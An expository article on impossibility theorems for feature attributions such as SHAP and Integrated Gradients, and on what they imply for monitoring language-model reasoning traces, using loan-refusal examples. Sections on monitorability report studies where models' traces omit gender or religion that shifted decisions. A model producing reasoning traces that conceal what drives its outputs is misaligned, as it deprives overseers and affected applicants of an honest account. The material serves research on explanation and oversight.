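# Impossibility theorems for explanations of AI models, and what they imply for monitoring reasoning traces

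## What attributions and reasoning traces are, and what an impossibility theorem says

An explanation of an AI model describes, in numbers or words, how the model arrived at a particular output. For models that score tables of data or classify images, the usual explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for its share in the output. The text a language model writes before its answer, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, also looks like an explanation. Impossibility theorems for explanations are mathematical results that limit what anyone can infer about a model from such material.

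Readers of an explanation have to decide which claims about the model follow from it. Suppose a bank refuses a man a loan. If the bank uses a scoring model, the explanation might assign −20 to income and 0 to sex. If it uses a language model, the reasoning trace might discuss his debts for three paragraphs without mentioning his sex. In both cases, readers have to decide whether it follows that the bank would also have refused a woman with the same finances.

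People have a legal interest in the answer. In *Automated credit assessment*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) considered the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation, and suggested that it could cover how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. In the United States, lenders must give reasons to applicants they decline, but the rules do not prescribe a form, according to *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022). This paper from the bank Wells Fargo proposes using feature attributions to give those reasons.

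*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case like the language-model half of the example. Seven language models were given up to 2,500 synthetic loan applications, each rewritten into a pair that differed in one attribute, and the study counted how often the decision flipped in each direction. In five of the seven models, the applicant's gender shifted approval rates by between 1.5 and 2.8 percentage points, always in favour of women, yet the traces cited gender as a reason in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped. The paper uses "bias" for any such systematic shift and leaves open whether a given shift is unfair.

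### Features, baselines and counterfactual questions

Here, a model is a function f that takes an input and returns an output. The scoring model takes a row of features, which are recorded properties such as income, debt and sex, and returns a score. The language model takes text, and the passages that give the applicant's sex or income serve as features.

A counterfactual question asks what f would output if some part of the input were different, for example, "Would the model have approved this man's application if the form had said he was a woman?" For a scoring model, this question has a definite answer, and anyone who can run the model can find it by changing that one entry and running the model again. The man can't run the model, so he has to infer the answer from the explanation.

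An attribution needs something to compare the input with. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) explain in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that when people blame a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Most models have no way to represent the absence of a feature such as income, so a reference input or a distribution of inputs, called the baseline, stands in for absence. For image models, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an all-black image. The choice is less obvious in lending, where Nair and colleagues list several candidates, including an imaginary applicant with near-maximum values on every feature, one with median values, and the nearest point at which the model would have approved the application. The same refusal can get different attributions under each baseline.

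### SHAP and Integrated Gradients on one small model

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which starts from the model's average output and reveals the input's features one at a time. SHAP credits each feature with the change in expected output when it is revealed. That change usually depends on which features were revealed earlier, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes a simpler variant called Baseline Shapley, which starts from the model's output on a single reference input instead of its average output, and switches features from their reference values to their actual ones.

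For the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the output at the baseline is 0. If x₁ is changed to 1 first, the output stays at 0, so x₁ gets no credit. Changing x₂ to 1 next raises the output to 1, so x₂ gets a credit of 1. In the other order, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1/2.

Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, moves all the features together along a straight line from baseline to input. For each feature, it averages the slope of the output with respect to that feature along the line, then multiplies the average by the feature's total change. For x₁·x₂, the slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, which rises evenly from 0 to 1 along the line and so averages 1/2. Since x₁ changes by 1, its attribution is again 1/2. The same is true of x₂, and the two attributions sum to f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) = 1.

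This agreement holds for any plain product of features, as Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) prove in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*. The two methods can differ on other functions. If f is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, while the Shapley calculation splits it equally between x₁ and x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other is somewhat subjective.

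Both SHAP and Integrated Gradients are complete, meaning their attributions add up to the output minus the average output on the baseline. Both are also linear, so if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature is scored on its own function alone. These properties concern how the scores are calculated, and they don't make a score equal to the effect of changing a feature. In the product example, setting x₁ back to 0 at the input (1, 1) lowers the output by 1, and raising x₁ to 1 at the baseline changes it by 0. The attribution of 1/2 is the average of 1 and 0, so it answers neither counterfactual question. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), a paper on reasons for credit refusals, makes the related point that numbers which add up exactly do not show that the lender picked an appropriate reference applicant.

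The choice can change the attributions a great deal. If the baseline in the product example is moved to (1, 0), x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1, because x₁ no longer differs between baseline and input. For the same reason, a bank that compares a refused man with an approved man will report a share of exactly zero for sex, however the model uses it. Conversely, Sundararajan and Najmi show that the version of SHAP that conditions on the features revealed so far can give a large share to a feature the model never reads, if that feature is correlated with one it does read. They note that this would mislead fairness audits.

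### How a language model produces a trace, and who reads it

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word, and each new token is added to the input for the next. If the model writes a trace before its answer, the trace is therefore part of the input when the model computes the answer. An attribution, by contrast, is calculated separately after the output, so deleting it would not change the loan decision.

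*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes what this feedback does inside a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, and within one step information moves only upward through the stack. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only through the written token, so a long enough chain of serial steps has to pass through the trace. But the loan application stays in the input throughout, so the answer can also draw on it directly, including the line that gives the applicant's sex. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, the evaluation group METR recommends thinking of the trace more as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning than as a narrative about the model's reasoning.

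A monitor is a person or model that reads a trace, an output or both to predict a stated property of the monitored model's behaviour. In the automated systems that Korbak and colleagues envision, the monitor flags suspicious cases, and the operator can then block the response, substitute a safer action or look more closely. A monitor may read the raw trace or the summary that some providers release in its place. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a summary can omit hesitations and backtracking, or add coherence that the raw trace lacked.

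### Faithful and monitorable

A trace is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the output. Some papers use the word more narrowly. Li and colleagues count a reasoning step as faithful only if the model's internal activations encode the step's content and this encoding helps cause the output. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures faithfulness by how much the trace helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions.

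Monitorability is how accurately a monitor can predict a specified property of the model's behaviour from the information available to it. It depends on the monitor and the property as well as the trace. A trace can be faithful without being monitorable, and vice versa.

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, give the neatest case of a faithful trace that is not monitorable: the trace is in French and the monitor reads no French. An experiment by Li and colleagues comes close to this with a monitor that could read every word. They had a jury of three language models grade security analyses that another model, DeepSeek-14B, had written, with the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer all in front of the jury. It matched the human grade in 42% of cases. Giving every analysis the most common grade would have scored 53%. A second human expert with the same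 materials agreed moderately well with the first, so it is hard to blame the materials. (The experiment does not fully establish that the traces were faithful, only that some of their content had internal support.)

A pair of loan applications from Arcuschin and colleagues, identical except for one sentence on religious affiliation, shows the reverse case. The model, Claude Sonnet 4, refused one and approved the other. In the trace for the refusal, the debt-to-income ratio was too serious a concern to overcome; in the trace for the approval, the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither trace cited religion. One flipped pair could be chance, but over 2,500 applications the model approved those with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. Such traces are not faithful, because they leave out something that moves the decision. A monitor could still use them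 to predict very well whether the model will refuse, but not to tell whether religion played a part.

### Sensitivity, specificity and guessing

Judging from attributions or traces whether a model uses the applicant's sex is like running a medical test, because the judgement can miss a model that does or flag one that doesn't. Sensitivity is how often the test flags a case that has the property, and specificity is how often it passes a case that doesn't. Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 loan models, of which 100 use the applicant's sex and 900 do not.

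| How the auditor flags models | Flags among the 100 that use sex | Flags among the 900 that do not | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A useful test | 80 | 180 | 80% | 80% |
| A coin flip | 50 | 450 | 50% | 50% |
| One model in ten, at random | 10 | 90 | 10% | 90% |
| No flags at all | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

An auditor who guesses at random can reach any sensitivity, but specificity falls by as much as sensitivity rises, and the two always sum to 100%. A test is informative only if its sum is higher. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a test is informative, because the auditor who flags nothing is right about 900 of the 1,000 models, while the useful test is right about only 800.

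*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter, worst-case standard for tests, which is the lowest chance of a correct verdict on any single model in the class. The table instead uses shares over a collection of models. Under the worst-case standard, a test that catches 99 models out of 100 and always misses the last has a sensitivity of zero.

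### How to read an impossibility theorem

An impossibility theorem for explanations shows that no procedure working from a given kind of evidence meets a given requirement for every model in a given class.

Suppose the bank that refused the man used one of two models. Model A scores applicants on income alone, and model B does the same but adds 10 points for women. Both approve applicants who score at least 45. The man's income is worth 40 points, and the bank compares him with an approved man whose income is worth 60. Under either model, the attribution is −20 for income and 0 for sex, which is the explanation he received. But model A would have refused a woman with his income, who would score 40, while model B would have given her 50 points and approved her.

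Any procedure that reads only these attributions receives the same numbers for A and B, so it must flag both with the same probability, q. Its worst-case sensitivity is therefore at most q, and its worst-case specificity is at most 1 − q. The two sum to at most 100%, which is no better than guessing.

The proof does not show that the attribution was wrong about model A, where sex plays no part, or how often banks build models like B. It also depends on the reference used. With an approved woman as the reference, the attribution to sex is −10 for model B and still 0 for model A, so it distinguishes the two models and the result no longer holds. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the same kind of limit without relying on such a convenient baseline, for complete and linear methods on classes of models about as rich as neural networks. They note that the class matters, since most attribution methods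 do identify a model correctly when it is known to be linear in its features.

When the man hears that a theorem rules out his inference, he should first check whether its conditions match his situation. If the bank will rerun the scoring model with one entry changed, the result gives him evidence of a kind the theorem doesn't cover. A single rerun of a language model is weaker evidence, because the same application can get different answers on different runs. The bank would have to compare approval rates over many runs with and without the change.

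## Stating the question as a test, and why attributions can fail it

Suppose the man the bank refused wants to apply again. His form lists his credit use, the share of his credit limit that he has drawn on, as 0. He wants to know whether this feature affects his score at all, and whether he should start using his credit card.

Bilodeau and colleagues make questions like these precise by sorting models into two sets, one for each answer. An attribution is enough to answer the question if someone can tell from it alone which set the bank's model belongs to. Let x be the man's row of data, xⱼ his value on feature j (here, credit use), and δ the largest change he is considering, say 0.2. Let x′ be any row that differs from x only in feature j, by at most δ.

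For the question "Does the score depend on this feature?", the two sets are:

- F₀, the models with f(x′) = f(x) for every such x′
- F₁, the models with |f(x′) − f(x)| ≥ ε for at least one such x′

Models whose output changes, but by less than ε, belong to neither set, so they don't count for or against a test. This is a test for spurious features, which are features that a model should ignore but may not, such as a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. (The formal definition in the paper compares f(x′) with 0 instead of with f(x), so a model with a constant score of 5 would count as using the feature. Comparing with f(x) fits the question better, and the argument below works for both.)

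The question "Should I raise it or lower it?" is about recourse, the steps a person can take to get a different decision. F₁ now contains the models whose average output over values up to δ above xⱼ is higher than their average over values up to δ below it, and F₀ contains the rest. The averages require a distribution over the new values, which depends on whether a person can, for example, set their credit use to exactly 0.1 or only promise to stay under 0.2. Since this man's credit use can't go below 0, he would compare the values above with his current score.

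A test is any rule h that takes the attribution and returns a probability of answering "F₁". Its worst-case sensitivity is the lowest value of h over all models in F₁, and its worst-case specificity is the lowest value of 1 − h over all models in F₀. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) points out that, for a language model, the question must also specify which output it is about, such as a single token or the whole answer.

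### The theorem and its proof

The theorem rests on one assumption about the models and one about the baseline. Both are easiest to state with a ramp function, r(z) = max(0, |z − xⱼ| − δ), which is zero within δ of the man's value and rises steadily beyond it.

The assumption about the models is that the class is rich enough that a model's behaviour far from the input can vary independently of its behaviour nearby. In symbols, F₀ and F₁ each contain both some model g that depends on feature j alone and g + K·r for every number K. Neural networks meet this condition easily. Their most common building block, the ReLU unit, outputs the larger of zero and a weighted sum of its inputs, so two extra units are enough to add a ramp.

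The baseline is assumed to sometimes fall outside the range the man is asking about. In symbols, P(|Xⱼ − xⱼ| > δ) > 0, where Xⱼ is the baseline's value on feature j. If the bank uses a single reference customer, that customer's credit use must differ from the man's by more than δ.

Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for every complete and linear attribution method and every test h,

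specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Random guessing already achieves equality, so no test based on the attribution beats it.

The proof starts from a model g that depends on feature j alone. The functions for all the other features are zero, so by linearity those features score 0, and by completeness feature j receives the whole difference between the output and its average on the baseline:

attribution to j = g(xⱼ) − E[g(Xⱼ)].

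Now add K·r to g. The ramp is zero near the input, so the man's score stays the same, and so does the answer to his question. But the average on the baseline changes by K·E[r(Xⱼ)], and E[r(Xⱼ)] is positive because the baseline sometimes falls where the ramp is positive. The attribution can therefore take any chosen value c, by setting

K = (g(xⱼ) − E[g(Xⱼ)] − c) / E[r(Xⱼ)].

We do this once with a model from F₀ and once with a model from F₁, using the same c. The man's question has opposite answers for the two resulting models, but each feature's attribution is the same in both. As with the two loan models in the earlier example, any test must treat them alike, so its sensitivity and specificity sum to at most 1, which proves the theorem.

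The proof uses only completeness and linearity, so calculating Shapley values more exactly or taking more steps along the path of Integrated Gradients doesn't help. Trusting only large attributions doesn't help either, because c can be arbitrarily large.

### Four models of credit use

Suppose the bank compares the man, whose credit use is 0, with a customer who has used his whole limit, so the baseline is 1. Each model in the table depends only on credit use and is linear between the values shown. With only one feature, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give f(0) − f(1).

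| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 0.2 | Score at 1 | Attribution to credit use | Effect of moving from 0 to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | +0.2 |
| B | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | −1 | 1 | +0.2 |
| D | 0 | −0.2 | −1 | 1 | −0.2 |

A shape like A or C is plausible, since a lender may prefer people who borrow a little and repay it to people with no record of borrowing. If the man reads an attribution of 0 as "credit use doesn't matter", he is wrong about A and B. He would be right about a model that ignores credit use, but that model also gets 0. If he reads an attribution of 1 as "my low credit use is helping me, so I should leave it alone", he is right about D but wrong about C.

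The construction in the proof turns A into C. The ramp is 0 up to 0.2 and reaches 0.8 at the baseline, so changing the attribution from 0 to 1 requires K = (0 − 0 − 1)/0.8 = −1.25. The same construction, with the same K, turns B into D.

All four attributions are correct. An attribution of 1, for example, means that the man's score would fall by 1 if he used his whole limit. That is also a counterfactual, but he asked what a small change would do, and the attribution doesn't determine that.

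### How often attributions mislead

The theorem shows only that problematic pairs of models exist. Banks don't choose their models to make attribution methods fail, and if most real models resembled D, someone who trusted the sign of the attribution would usually be right.

Bilodeau and colleagues respond with a proposition about models drawn at random. In a simple case (n = 2 in their notation), the attribution has the wrong sign with a probability of at least about 0.29. This result requires the baseline to have a mean of zero, which the proof in the appendix assumes but the proposition doesn't state. With a fixed baseline of 0.866, the sign is wrong only about 1% of the time.

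A calculation with random quadratics shows how much the baseline matters. Let f(z) = az + bz², where a and b are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. At the input 1, the slope is a + 2b. If the baseline is −1 or 1 with equal probability, its mean is zero and the average output on it is b, so the attribution is (a + b) − b = a. This does not depend on b, and its sign differs from the slope's in about 35% of draws. If the baseline is always 0.9, the attribution is 0.1a + 0.19b, which is almost exactly proportional to the slope, and the signs differ in fewer than 1% of draws. A baseline that close to the input also violates the theorem's assumption for any δ of 0.1 or more.

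The objection is partly right. A reader who knows that the reference is close to the input, and that the model is smooth between the two, has good reason to trust the sign. But the references that lenders consider, such as an applicant with near-maximum values on every feature, can be far from the input.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on trained networks, using eight tabular and image datasets, with 10 networks for each dataset and 20 examples to explain. They turned the attributions into verdicts using 40 different thresholds, so that the results would not depend on one cut-off. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing. Because nobody had built these networks to defeat the methods, the experiments are better evidence of how the methods perform in ordinary use than the theorem is, though they don't give an error rate for any particular lender's model.

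*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) reports how often explanations of lending decisions contain something the applicant can use. With a logistic regression model on the HELOC dataset of home-equity credit applications, 41.0% of the people refused could have reversed the decision by changing a single feature. The explanations highlighted up to four top-scoring features, but only 22.7% of SHAP explanations included such a feature. The figure was 29.7% for a variant of SHAP that accounts for which features people can change.

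The theorem can't be the reason for this failure, because logistic regression is a very simple model, linear in the features up to a fixed rescaling of the output. The features that contributed most to a refusal were often ones the applicant couldn't change enough, so an explanation can identify the model correctly and still be poor advice.

### Simple models and small changes

If the model is known to be linear, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d + constant, the attribution to feature j is wⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]). Anyone who knows the baseline can divide by xⱼ − E[Xⱼ] to recover the weight wⱼ, which determines the effect of any change to that feature. The theorem doesn't apply, because adding a ramp to a linear model makes it nonlinear.

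The division matters, though. If earning more would raise a man's score but his income is below the baseline average, the attribution is negative. If his income equals the average, the attribution is 0 whatever the weight.

Gradients fall outside the theorem for a different reason, which is that they aren't complete. The gradient gives the slope of the output with respect to each feature at the input, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that it can pass a test about local change if δ is small enough. How small δ must be depends on how quickly the slope changes. Suppose the slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in the feature. Then the largest change in output within δ of the input, divided by δ, differs from the size of the slope by at most βδ/2. A slope threshold of 3ε/4 therefore separates models where this ratio is at most ε/2 from models where it exceeds ε, whenever δ is below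 ε/(2β).

In the credit example, the slope at 0 is +1 for A and C and −1 for B and D, which gives the right answer for any change up to 0.2. It gives the wrong answer for larger changes, since C has a slope of +1 at 0 but a score of −1 at the other end. The man can't tell where the slope stops giving the right answer, because he can't work out β from the slope at one point.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, turn this dependence on background knowledge into a general theory. They start with all the models in a class that would give the man the score he received, and the explanation rules out some of them. Excluding a few models isn't enough if the rest can still do almost anything on other inputs, so they call the explanation informative only if the remaining set is also less complex. They measure this with Rademacher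 complexity, which is how well the set's functions can fit random labels of +1 and −1 at n randomly drawn inputs.

By this standard, gradients are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1. One can take a function that fits the random labels as well as possible and bend it in a tiny region around the input until it has the required slope there, without changing its values at the labelled points. Gradients are also uninformative for the class of functions that stay within some small distance of a straight line, because a tiny but steep ripple can produce any slope. They become informative once both the slope and how fast it changes are limited.

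SHAP needs a different argument because it averages the model's output over much of the input space, so changing the function only near the input usually won't produce the required scores. Günther and colleagues consider decision trees of unlimited depth, which split the input space into boxes and give each box a constant output. The SHAP values at an input depend only on the tree's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one exact feature value with that input. If the features vary continuously, randomly drawn points almost never share one. A deep enough tree can therefore fit any labels inside boxes too small to affect the SHAP values, and use the rest of the space to produce the required attribution. The result holds even for sums of one-feature trees, where SHAP scores each function separately. If the trees' depth has a known limit, SHAP is informative for large enough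 n.

A reader can still learn something from an "uninformative" attribution. Anyone who knows the man's score can add up the SHAP values and work out the model's average output. Any drop in complexity makes an attribution "informative", so even an informative one may not tell the man whether to use his card.

In practice, the theory implies that an applicant should ask the bank for more than the attribution. Günther and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose that the model is simple or smooth, or state how much the explanation varies within a certain distance of the input. They prove that a gradient with such a guarantee is informative for models whose slopes are limited, even if there is no limit on how fast those slopes change. The applicant then has to trust the guarantee, or someone has to check it.

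### Using many attributions instead of one

Enouen and Liu (2025) object in *InstaSHAP* that Bilodeau and colleagues expect too much of a single number in their tests. In their example, f(x₁, x₂) = cos(2πx₁) + sin(2πx₂), the SHAP value of x₁ is cos(2πx₁). This is 0 when x₁ is 1/4, which doesn't mean that the model ignores x₁. They propose moving one feature at a time through all its possible values and recalculating the SHAP values at each one. They call the result the SHAP trace, which is unrelated to reasoning traces.

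For model A in the credit example, the trace gives the attribution A(z) − A(1) at every credit use z. The man could see from this curve that his score would be higher at 0.2. Enouen and Liu show that the trace is enough to answer all the questions Bilodeau and colleagues pose if the model has no interactions, meaning that the effect of one feature never depends on the value of another.

The trace can also be misleading when features interact. For the product x₁·x₂ with baseline (0, 0), the attribution to x₁ is x₁x₂/2. At x₂ = 1, its trace rises with a slope of 1/2, while the model's output rises with a slope of 1. The trace shows the right direction but only half the size of the effect.

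To check whether interactions matter, Enouen and Liu suggest training a generalized additive model, which is a sum of one-feature functions, on the same data, and being wary of SHAP if it can't match the original model's accuracy. Their own results give reason for caution. At predicting the type of tree covering a piece of land, the additive model was 72.4% accurate and an ordinary neural network was 80.4% accurate. On photographs of 200 bird species, an additive version of an image network reached 33.2% accuracy and the full network reached 65.0%.

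Failing this check is a clearer result than passing it. Enouen and Liu prove that when features are correlated, some additive models still have interactions in the statistical sense that matters for their version of SHAP. Two models can also be equally accurate without computing the same function, so it is safer to train the additive model to reproduce the original model's outputs.

Scientists and data analysts already combine many attributions by averaging the absolute SHAP values of each feature over a dataset, then discarding the features with the lowest averages. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show that this can fail even when a feature's average is 0. For data that lie in a ring, they construct a model whose output clearly depends on a feature, although that feature's SHAP value is exactly 0 at every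 data point.

This is possible because the usual version of SHAP combines feature values from different rows, so it runs the model on combinations that never occur in the data. In the ring example, the outputs on those combinations cancel the feature's effect on the real rows.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also give a remedy, which is to shuffle each column of the data separately before calculating SHAP values. This takes only a few lines of code and creates rows with combinations of values that the original data lacked. They prove that if a feature's SHAP value is 0 at every point the shuffling could produce, the model's output doesn't depend on the feature at any of those points, which include all the real data. They also prove an approximate version, in which a small average over shuffled data means that removing the feature has little effect on the output on that data. The approximate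 version holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular way to approximate SHAP values, whether or not the approximation is accurate.

This doesn't contradict Bilodeau and colleagues, whose theorem is about using the attribution at one input to answer a question about that input. An auditor could use a low shuffled average to argue that a lender's model makes little use of sex. A high average would be harder to interpret, because sex might matter only for combinations of features that no real applicant has.

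### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly, then answering it directly by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. The four models in the table fall into pairs whose members have indistinguishable attributions, but a single run at a credit use of 0.2 separates A and C from B and D.

Questions about a range of values take more runs. For recourse, the bank can draw values above and below the man's own, run the model on each, and compare the two averages. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the true averages differ by 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that 300 runs on each side are enough to get the direction right with 95% probability. The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so a difference of 0.01 would take about 30,000 runs on each side.

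The bank can test whether the model depends on a feature at all by trying random values in the range and looking for a change in the score. If the score changes by at least ε on 1% of the range, 299 random runs will find such a change with 95% probability. Even if the bank finds no change, the score might still change in a very narrow band of values. Only knowledge of the model, such as a limit on its slope, can rule that out.

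Searching over several features at once takes more queries. Bilodeau and colleagues give a figure of 20,000 queries for one such search, which looks for a peak in the model's output within a box around the input. The figure assumes that the peak is away from the edges of the box. If the peak is at a corner, only part of the region around it is inside the box, so random queries hit that region less often. With three features, an eighth of the region is inside, so the search could take eight times as many queries.

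These numbers of runs aren't necessarily high compared with the computation an attribution takes. An exact SHAP calculation considers every subset of the features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets. The bigger obstacle for the man is that he needs the bank to do the runs. But if he asks for his score at three or four specific levels of credit use, the answer is easier to check than an explanation would be.

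He should still choose the altered rows carefully. Changing only the credit-use entry shows how the model treats that entry. But if he starts using his card, his total debt and monthly payments will change too, so the bank should rerun the model on the whole form as it would look in six months.

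## Choosing an explanation method: properties that cannot be had together

A bank can answer an applicant directly by rerunning its model on an altered form. Most applicants instead get a single explanation, produced by a method the lender chooses. The lender might want the scores to add up to the total, the advice to work, similar applicants to get similar explanations, and the text to be short enough to read. Several theorems show that no method can guarantee certain combinations of these properties for every model. The lender therefore has to give something up, and how much that matters depends on how the reader will use the explanation.

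### Recovering the output or following the slope

A neural network built from ReLU units is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into regions, and inside each region the output is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, w·x + b. The weights and the constant can differ between regions.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, consider two properties that an attribution might have for such a model:

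- Weak dependence on the input: every input in a region gets the same scores. This makes sense if the scores should reflect how the model responds to changes, because the response is the same throughout the region. The gradient has this property.
- Recoverability: anyone who has the scores and the input can calculate the output. For methods with a baseline, it is enough to calculate the difference between the two outputs from the scores at both points. Srinivas and Fleuret call this completeness, but it is looser than the completeness of SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose scores must add up to that difference.

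They prove that no attribution method has both properties for all piecewise linear models. The proof is a matter of counting. With D features, a region has D weights and one constant, which makes D + 1 numbers, but an attribution has only D. Some pair of models with different weights or constants in the region must therefore get the same scores. If readers could recover the output from the scores, the two models would have to agree at every input in the region, so their weights and constants would be equal after all. (The counting assumes that the scores vary continuously with the weights and the constant. Otherwise a method could pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits.)

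For example, the one-feature models 2x and 2x − 1 both have a slope of 2, but their outputs at x = 3 are 6 and 5, so you can't tell from the slope which output is correct.

Integrated Gradients keeps recoverability and gives up weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the cost with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions are:

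| Input | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ | Slope for x₁ | Slope for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

At all three inputs, a small increase in x₁ has three times the effect of the same increase in x₂, but the attributions rank the features differently at each one. The path from the baseline to (1.5, 1.5) is mostly in the lower region, where x₂ has the larger weight.

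This function doesn't force the trade-off because its constants are 0 in both regions. Multiplying the gradient by the input therefore gives the output, which at (4, 4) is 3 × 4 + 1 × 4 = 16. Srinivas and Fleuret list models without constants, and cases where the input and the baseline lie in the same region, as exceptions. Trained networks usually have a constant for every neuron, so the trade-off will usually apply to a lender with a distant baseline.

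"Full gradients" have both properties because they give scores to the constants as well as the features. For a ReLU network, the output is exactly the sum of each feature times its slope, plus the sum of each constant times its slope. For example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has output 1 and slope 0 at x = 2, so the feature gets 0 and the constant at the front gets 1. But this method adds a score for every constant, and a loan applicant can't act on a score for a neuron.

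For images, Srinivas and Fleuret combine the scores into a single map, which brings the trade-off back. The best way to combine the scores depended on the task. Taking absolute values worked well for choosing the least important pixels to black out in photographs, but badly for choosing which pixels to erase to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3, because the second task depends on whether a pixel counts for or against the 8.

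A lender who has to account for the whole difference between an applicant's score and a reference customer's score needs a complete method, but shouldn't present the resulting ranking of features as a guide to what the applicant should change.

### Advice that works or advice that varies smoothly

An applicant who wants a different decision needs an explanation that points towards a change that works. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) formalises this requirement. Suppose an applicant with input x can change it by a distance of at most δ and needs a gain of at least τ. An attribution is recourse sensitive if it points from x straight towards some reachable input that gives that gain, whenever one exists. The size of the attribution doesn't matter, and if no reachable input gives that gain, any attribution qualifies.

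Many researchers also want explanations to be robust, which here means continuous, so that two nearly identical applicants get nearly identical explanations. Fokkema and colleagues prove that for every δ above 0 and every τ, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust. The proof assumes mild conditions, mainly that some applicants can achieve the required gain and that achieving it requires a change.

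An example with one feature is enough to show why. Suppose a lender's score equals x², where x is the repayment period in years minus 5, so five-year loans score lowest. Applicants need 0.5 more points and can change the period by up to a year.

| Period requested | Gain from one year less | Gain from one year more |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7 years | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 years | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5.3 years | 0.4 | 1.6 |

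An applicant with a 4.7-year loan can gain 0.5 points only by shortening it, so the attribution must be negative. At 5.3 years the attribution must be positive, because only a longer loan gains that much. A continuous attribution must therefore be 0 somewhere in between. But every applicant in that range can gain 0.5 points by changing the loan length in at least one direction, and an attribution of 0 indicates neither direction.

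SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over small random shifts of the input, gives 2x for this score. This explanation varies smoothly, but it is 0 for the applicant who asks for exactly five years, even though asking for a year more or less would raise the score by one point.

Counterfactual explanations have the opposite fault. They report the nearest input that would get the desired result, so they are always recourse sensitive, but a small change in the input can change the explanation abruptly. Suppose two applicants have repayment periods that differ by a week, one just under five years and the other just over. The first would learn that shortening the period by about eight months is enough, and the second would learn that lengthening it by about eight months is enough.

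Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness first, because the purpose of recourse is to help people change the decision. That seems right, since both applicants get advice that works. The jump matters more when people compare their letters and suspect unequal treatment, or when an auditor uses stability as a measure of quality and marks down the method with the better advice. The jump itself happens only at exactly five years, but everyone close to five years has a near neighbour with the opposite advice. (Robustness in this sense compares applicants under one fixed model. Retraining the model can change explanations too.)

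The simplest remedy is to report every direction that works. Applicants near five years would then see both options, and the list could change gradually from one applicant to the next.

Another remedy is to restrict the bank's model so that the set of applications it approves is convex, meaning that it also approves any blend of two approved applications. Fokkema and colleagues prove that the nearest approved application is then unique and changes continuously with the applicant's own, provided applicants can change every feature. Linear scoring models have convex approved sets, but adding a single squared feature can make the set non-convex.

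Another of the paper's examples was inspired by Van Erven's trouble getting a photo accepted for a Dutch railway card. Van Erven and his coauthors built a checker that squares the difference in average brightness between the person and the background, and rejects photos with too little contrast. For one rejected photo, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple model to the outputs on altered copies of the input) each gave every pixel the same score. Changing every pixel's brightness by the same amount doesn't change the contrast, so none of the four explanations would have helped get the photo accepted.

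### Accuracy on one range of inputs or another

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods all fit a linear model to the original model on a collection of altered inputs, called a neighbourhood. The methods differ in which neighbourhood they use and in whether they match the original model's outputs or its slopes.

| Method | Altered inputs it uses |
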